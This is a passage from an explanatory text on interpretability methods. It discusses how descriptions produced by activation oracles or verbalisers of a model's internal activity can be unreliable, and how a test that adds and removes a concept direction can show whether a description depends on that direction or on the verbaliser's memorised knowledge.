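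Descriptions also contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones late in training, but the descriptions then became less sensitive to injected concepts. Neither looking for recurring claims nor rewarding accurate ones helps much with lemons, because a verbaliser that relies on memory would consistently and correctly say that lemons are sour.

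An answer that leaves out a property is no more reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, and finds that some have blind spots for particular concepts. Offering a list of answers may help. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that oracles identified a hidden word more accurately when they scored each candidate than when they answered freely. For lemons, the candidates could be "sour", "sweet", "salty" and "bitter", but researchers would then have to choose the property first, which free answers don't require.

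The subtraction test can check the verbaliser too. Researchers can remove the sourness direction from the activity at "lemons", add it to the activity at "pears", and generate a new description after each change. If the lemons are no longer described as sour and the pears now are, the verbaliser's output depends on that direction. If the lemons are still described as sour and the pears as sweet, the output probably comes from what the verbaliser learned about fruit in training.
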